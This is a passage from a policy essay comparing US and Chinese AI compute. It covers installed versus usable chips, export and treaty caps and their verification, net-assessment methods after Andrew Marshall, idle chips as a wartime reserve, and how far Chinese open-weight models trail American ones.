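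Jeffrey Kessler, a senior American export official, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. That is hard to reconcile with the Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Those chips count against a Chinese company's allowance under the American licence but do not add to the compute on Chinese territory.

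### Limits on installed stock

American rules also restrict exports for large supercomputers in China. The definition quoted in KPMG (2022) covers systems with a theoretical peak of at least 100 PFLOP/s at 64 bits, or 200 PFLOP/s at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. Because it is based on theoretical peak, it includes machines that are idle. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit limit, since each has a peak of 67 TFLOP/s at that precision.

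The diffusion rule of January 2025 applied a similar idea to whole countries. It limited the chips that Saudi Arabia and many other countries could each import to a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 each. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule before companies had to comply with it, so nobody knows how well the caps would have worked.

Some proposed international treaties would limit or monitor clusters. A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The threshold is so low because the agreement is meant to stop the development of superintelligence.

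Inspectors enforcing such a limit have good reasons to count installed compute. A chip's rating is public, a laboratory can test it, and inspectors can count the chips in a building. To measure usable compute, they would need continuous access to the operator's job records and some way to detect false ones. Few companies or governments would allow a rival to see that much of their work.

A country can also put idle chips to use quickly. The hypothetical Country B has 2 million H100e installed but delivers 107,100 H100e of usable compute. If it powered and ran its chips as well as Country A does, it would deliver 518,400. A treaty that capped usable compute at 110,000 H100e would let Country B keep all its chips, and the country could later reach almost five times the cap without buying more.

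How quickly an operator can close the gap between nominal and effective compute depends on its cause. An operator can assign jobs to idle chips within days, and better software can raise model FLOPs utilization within weeks. A new grid connection can take years, and inspectors can often see the construction in satellite images. It would therefore be safer to discount compute for missing power than for idle chips or poor software, provided that the owner could not move the unpowered chips to another site.

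The case against nominal caps is that equal limits can have very unequal effects. Suppose the United States and China each agreed to install no more than 1 million H100e. At that limit, using the larger-discount estimate for the end of 2025, the American chips would deliver about 173,000 effective H100e and the Chinese chips about 85,000. China could reasonably ask for a higher cap, and the United States could reply that the difference would disappear as Chinese software and operators improved.

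The effect of a cap on arithmetic speed also depends on which chips are used. One million H100e could consist of 1 million H100s or about 6.7 million H20s. The H20s would have the combined memory speed of 8 million H100s, so their owner could run far more inference under the same cap. A verifier could set a separate limit on total memory speed, as the 2026 export policy does for single chips.

Rented compute creates a larger loophole. A limit on chips in China would miss the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, while a limit on chips in Malaysia would count some of those same machines against Malaysia, even though its own developers may not use them. Counting by user would solve this, but verifiers would need cloud companies' customer records. The 2026 policy on H200s partly moves toward counting by user: applicants must list remote users located or headquartered in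 China or seven other places, and the buyer must screen out unauthorized customers.

A limit on cluster size needs a rule for where a cluster ends. The American definition of a supercomputer uses volume, so an operator could avoid it by spreading the racks over a larger hall. Distance is not a reliable test either, since China Unicom has reported training a model across 300 kilometres with little loss of speed. The capacity of the links matters more, so inspectors would have to examine switches and cables as well as count chips. Even then, the limit would restrict training far more than inference.

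## What the gap means for net assessment

Net assessment compares rivals' strengths by asking how each could use its resources against the other. A defence planner can use it to try to work out what a rival could do with its chips in a crisis or a war, whereas a treaty inspector needs to know whether a country has more chips than a limit allows. Andrew Marshall, who later led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades, described the difficulties of net assessment in 1966 while at the RAND Corporation, and most of them apply to AI chips as well as to tanks.

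### Why Marshall distrusted force counts

Marshall argued in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966) that a country has military power only relative to a particular opponent in a particular situation. Most published comparisons listed troops, divisions and weapons. Marshall called this an evasion because such lists leave out distance, bases and supplies and cannot show how a fight would end. In 1940, for example, Germany defeated French and British forces that roughly matched its own in size and equipment.

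A proper estimate would need information on each side's present and future forces, and a method for calculating the result in each contingency. Marshall thought the existing methods were poor because they tended to assume that both sides would handle their forces equally well, whereas real wars are full of human error, misguided doctrine and unimaginative planning.

He was more interested in an attempt to map how far each country could support its forces. Analysts drew lines across Asia showing where the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied. The line where the two countries could support equal forces was rather far inside the continent, even in difficult areas such as India's northern border, contrary to a common view at the time. A similar exercise for compute would estimate how much each country could deliver to a given task by a given date.

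In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Kitchen (2026) criticizes modern rankings on similar grounds. Military spending, for example, rises with cost overruns and corruption, which add nothing to a country's capability. Nigeria's GDP grew by 89 per cent overnight in 2014 when its statisticians revised their figures, so a formula based on GDP would have rated the country almost twice as powerful. China's official computing total may contain a smaller jump of the same kind, if officials began counting some existing centres in late 2025.

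Kitchen explains that net assessors have therefore avoided combined scores and preferred to study each part of a rivalry separately. But these studies can go on for years without producing a usable model. The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* quotes Marshall admitting in 1999 that analysts still had no framework for judging the effect of information warfare.

### Gross and net resources

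The political scientist Michael Beckley has proposed a single number that allows for waste. In his book *Unrivaled* (2018), he argues that GDP exaggerates the power of poor, populous countries because it does not subtract what they spend on feeding, policing and protecting their people. Christopher Layne describes Beckley's index in the introduction to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of the book by other scholars:

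> net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person = GDP² ÷ population

If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous country gets a quarter of the other's score. Beckley argues that net measures predict the outcomes of past wars and disputes between great powers better than gross measures.

A critic on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva objected to Beckley's use of income per person because low incomes can also make armed forces cheaper to build and field. In the roundtable, Emma Ashford welcomes the attention to costs but argues that Beckley's policy advice does not follow from his evidence, because if China is as weak as he argues and its neighbours can resist it on their own, the United States has less reason to contain it.

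Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, questions how much the size of the leader's advantage matters (Lind 2024). Lind compared each country that scholars agree was a great power between 1820 and 1990 with the strongest state of its time. Some had only a quarter or a third of the leader's GDP and still competed vigorously with it. The Soviet Union sustained a rivalry with the United States for decades, although even at the Soviet peak its GDP was only about 44 per cent of America's.

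Usable compute resembles Beckley's net resources because it subtracts what is lost to unpowered chips, idle hours and slow software from a gross total. But part of this deduction is reversible, since a government can put idle chips to work during a war but can't stop feeding its people. Usable compute also still includes the compute that hospitals, banks and other essential services need every day, which is the closest equivalent to Beckley's welfare costs.

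Lind's figures do not transfer directly to compute either. China had about an eighth as much installed compute as the United States at the end of 2025, half the lowest GDP share that Lind mentions. But a state funds almost everything it does from GDP, while compute is one input among many. There is also no historical list of computing powers from which to work out a minimum.

### What a usable-compute estimate leaves out

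For a given contingency, an assessor can start with usable compute and adjust it:

> available compute = usable compute at home + mobilized reserve + accessible compute abroad − losses from attack − essential civilian use

The result still depends on who can direct the chips. A few private companies own most American AI compute, so officials would have few companies to negotiate with, but customers already use much of it. China's government could probably give orders quickly to the state telecoms companies, but directing the rest of the country's compute would be harder, because the national platform could schedule only about 7 per cent of official AI computing capacity.

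Rented compute is the easiest part of a country's compute for a rival to remove. In the estimate that discounts China's compute more heavily, chips inside China delivered about 153,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad delivered another 177,000. Losing every rental would cut the compute available to Chinese users by 54 per cent. If American companies owned all the rented chips and took over their use, the American advantage would grow from about 7.5 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

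A real cut-off would probably be less complete. Washington could order Oracle to stop serving ByteDance, but Tencent's supplier is Japanese, and Japan's government might not want to join the dispute. Chinese companies could also prepare by keeping copies of their models and data in China. A cut-off would then slow them down, but they could keep using what they had already built.

The United States faces similar uncertainty about its partners. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes an agreement for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If all were B200s, one year's imports would equal 1.25 million H100e, more than two-thirds of ChinaTalk's count for the Chinese mainland. Egan favours such partnerships but wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest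 allies.

Marshall warned against simply adding up the forces of an alliance, because its members may have different interests in a given contingency. For example, the Emirates could cut off electricity to the campus. An assessor should therefore count the chips there as available to the United States only in crises where the two governments are likely to agree.

Large data centres are also exposed to attack. An enemy could find them by their cooling towers, which Epoch AI uses to help estimate a site's capacity. Damage to a substation could stop every chip at a site, and Colossus 2 alone has about 1.1 million H100e. China's hundreds of small centres would be harder to destroy, though they cannot easily train a large model together. Distance protects most American sites from conventional attack but not from sabotage or hacking. Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, so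 a war over Taiwan could leave the United States with little more than the chips it already had.

The available compute then has to be compared with what the military task needs, which can be surprisingly little. Suppose an army runs a million streams of text at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, on a model with 50 billion active parameters. Each token takes about 100 billion operations:

> 10^6 × 50 × 100 × 10^9 = 5 × 10^18 operations per second

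At 10 per cent of their 8-bit peak, about 25,000 H100s could do this work. That is 1.4 per cent of ChinaTalk's count for the mainland, so both countries have more than enough, and an eightfold American lead would make little difference. The lead would matter much more in a race to develop a better model, or in a hacking campaign where each additional AI agent could try another target. A drone that recognizes targets with its own chip does not need a data centre in flight.

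### Idle chips as a reserve

An assessor can count idle chips separately from those in use, as armies count reservists separately from active troops, because both take time to bring into use. In the estimate with the larger discount, China had 1.44 million H100e with power at the end of 2025, half of them idle. Raising the occupied share from 50 to 80 per cent would bring another 432,000 into use. If they ran as well as those already in use, China's usable compute would rise from 153,000 to 245,000 H100e.

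The gain would probably be smaller, because many idle chips are lesser-known makes with poor software. If they reached an MFU of 15 per cent instead of 25, the total would be 208,000 H100e.

The United States also has a reserve of idle chips. Raising its occupied share from 80 to 95 per cent would add about 467,000 H100e of usable compute, three times what all the chips in China delivered before mobilization. Counting only China's reserve would therefore exaggerate how much a crisis could narrow the gap.

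Putting idle chips to work takes up to four steps. The times below are rough estimates for ordinary commercial projects, and a government in a hurry might finish sooner.

| Step | Work required | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Install, connect and cool chips that are in storage | Weeks in a finished building, up to two years at a new site |
| Networking | Connect the racks to each other and the site to its users | Weeks to months |
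| Software | Adapt programs to the chips and fix faults | Days for a well-supported model, months for an unusual one |
| Staff | Find engineers who can run the cluster and repair it | Depends on how many sites need them at once |

Staff could be the tightest limit on bringing idle centres into use. Epoch AI reports that Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers, including Baidu and Tencent, to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips and keep them running. If 250 idle centres each needed a team for two weeks and 50 teams were available, the work would take ten weeks, which would be too slow for a crisis of a few days but fast enough for a year-long war.

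Reassigning busy chips is quicker than bringing idle ones into use, because busy chips already have power, networks and staff. Moving a third of China's working compute to military tasks would free about 51,000 H100e, almost as much as the poorly performing idle chips would add. Moving a tenth of America's would free 249,000 H100e. Either country would lose the services those chips had been providing.

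In their Atlantic Council article, Mishra and Strier suggested that countries prepare a continuity plan for AI compute, and possibly a strategic reserve, to protect essential public research and government functions. They also proposed using the computers in self-driving trucks parked overnight as a "virtual" supercomputer. China's empty data centres are an accidental reserve, and their owners have little commercial reason to keep them ready. Such a reserve also loses value quickly. If a country's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, idle chips that made up 10 per cent of it at the start make up 4 per cent at the end.

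### Overrating and underrating a rival

In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and the fear encouraged an American build-up. Such mistakes become more expensive because of what Marshall called the symmetry syndrome, in which planners who see an opponent buy bombers tend to buy more bombers themselves instead of improving their air defences. A government alarmed by China's 2,592 EFLOPS might likewise build more data centres when better protection against the theft of its models would do more for its security.

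Underrating a rival can lead to surprise. Egan notes that DeepSeek released R1 little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and that the two models performed about equally well. Anyone who judged Chinese developers only by their restricted chip supply would probably have expected a longer delay.

Policy arguments in both directions have relied on weak evidence. In 2025 Jensen Huang said that China was "right behind us" in AI computing. Epoch AI found some support for this in chip specifications, since the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. Production figures suggested a wider gap, since Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Huang was also lobbying President Trump to allow more exports and warned that Nvidia would otherwise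 lose $5.5 billion.

Reports of idle clusters can lead to the opposite error of underestimating China's effective compute. The Strategist cited low utilization at some data centres in western China to argue that the country needed more than abundant electricity. An American official who assumed utilization was equally low nationwide would overlook the full clusters at China's largest technology companies.

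A simple rule compares the costs of the two errors. If p is the probability that the rival is strong, taking precautions makes sense when:

> p × cost of being surprised > (1 − p) × cost of needless precautions

If surprise would do four times as much harm as needless precautions, the precautions are worthwhile whenever p is above 20 per cent. But the rival can make the same calculation. Two governments that each see a 25 per cent chance of falling behind would both start building, and each could take the other's new data centres as proof that it was right to worry. Estimates of the harm from needless precautions should therefore include the rival's likely response. That harm is smaller for defensive measures, such as securing models against theft, than for a larger cluster or a new export ban.

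### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Model performance is a check on all these estimates. Chinese companies had between 9 and 14 per cent of the world's installed AI compute at the end of 2025, depending on whether the total includes rented chips. If national compute alone determined model quality, their models should have been far behind.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match closed ones. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that the American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

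Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, 64 days after the release of Fable 5.1, and this delay grows daily until a better open model appears. Moonshot had already begun selling access to the model on 23 October, 52 days after that release (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they do not directly compare China with the United States. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, even though the United States has far more compute than China. The American companies with the strongest models keep them closed.

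Better algorithms explain only a small part of why China trails by just 93 days. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by about 23 per cent in 93 days, while making up for an eightfold shortage of compute would take three halvings, or about two years. Followers can save more than this average suggests, because they can skip approaches that failed for the leader.

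Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could save even more. Egan says many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how for R1, through distillation or informal conversations in Silicon Valley, but this is unproven. Moonshot would have had less than two months to learn from Fable 5.1 before launching K3.1 Pro, though it could have learned from older models for longer.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives better evidence of how Moonshot improved its model so quickly. The company kept the base of its previous model, Kimi K3, so it did not have to repeat pre-training. By its own account, it added substantially more reinforcement learning, which suits a country with scattered chips.

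The concentration of good chips probably explains China's strong models better than algorithms do. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 39,000 H100s running for 100 days at 30 per cent of their 16-bit peak. That number of chips is 2 per cent of ChinaTalk's count for the mainland, so one company with a good cluster can build a strong model even if the country is short of compute. Epoch AI found that more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to save their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for inference.

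Unreleased models could hide a larger American lead. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies also test models before release, so only the difference in waiting time affects the comparison. If American developers hold their models back three months longer than Moonshot does, the real delay is about six months instead of three.

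The choice of benchmark changes the estimated delay by a similar amount. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a delay of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 at launch on a different Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

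The trend is a problem for forecasts based on chip supply. In July 2025, Egan expected the capability gap between the two countries to widen if technical trends continued and export controls increasingly constrained China. By Raschka's measure, the delay at release instead fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows a fall, from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. The forecast could still be right about unreleased models, but the public evidence suggests the gap is narrowing.

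China's shortage of compute is easier to see in how many people its companies can serve. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of capacity. Publishing the model's weights gave Moonshot a way around the shortage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing weights lets a developer draw on computing capacity that other companies have built. Those companies can keep running the model for their own customers even if Moonshot loses its rented chips, but the Chinese government cannot direct their machines in a crisis.
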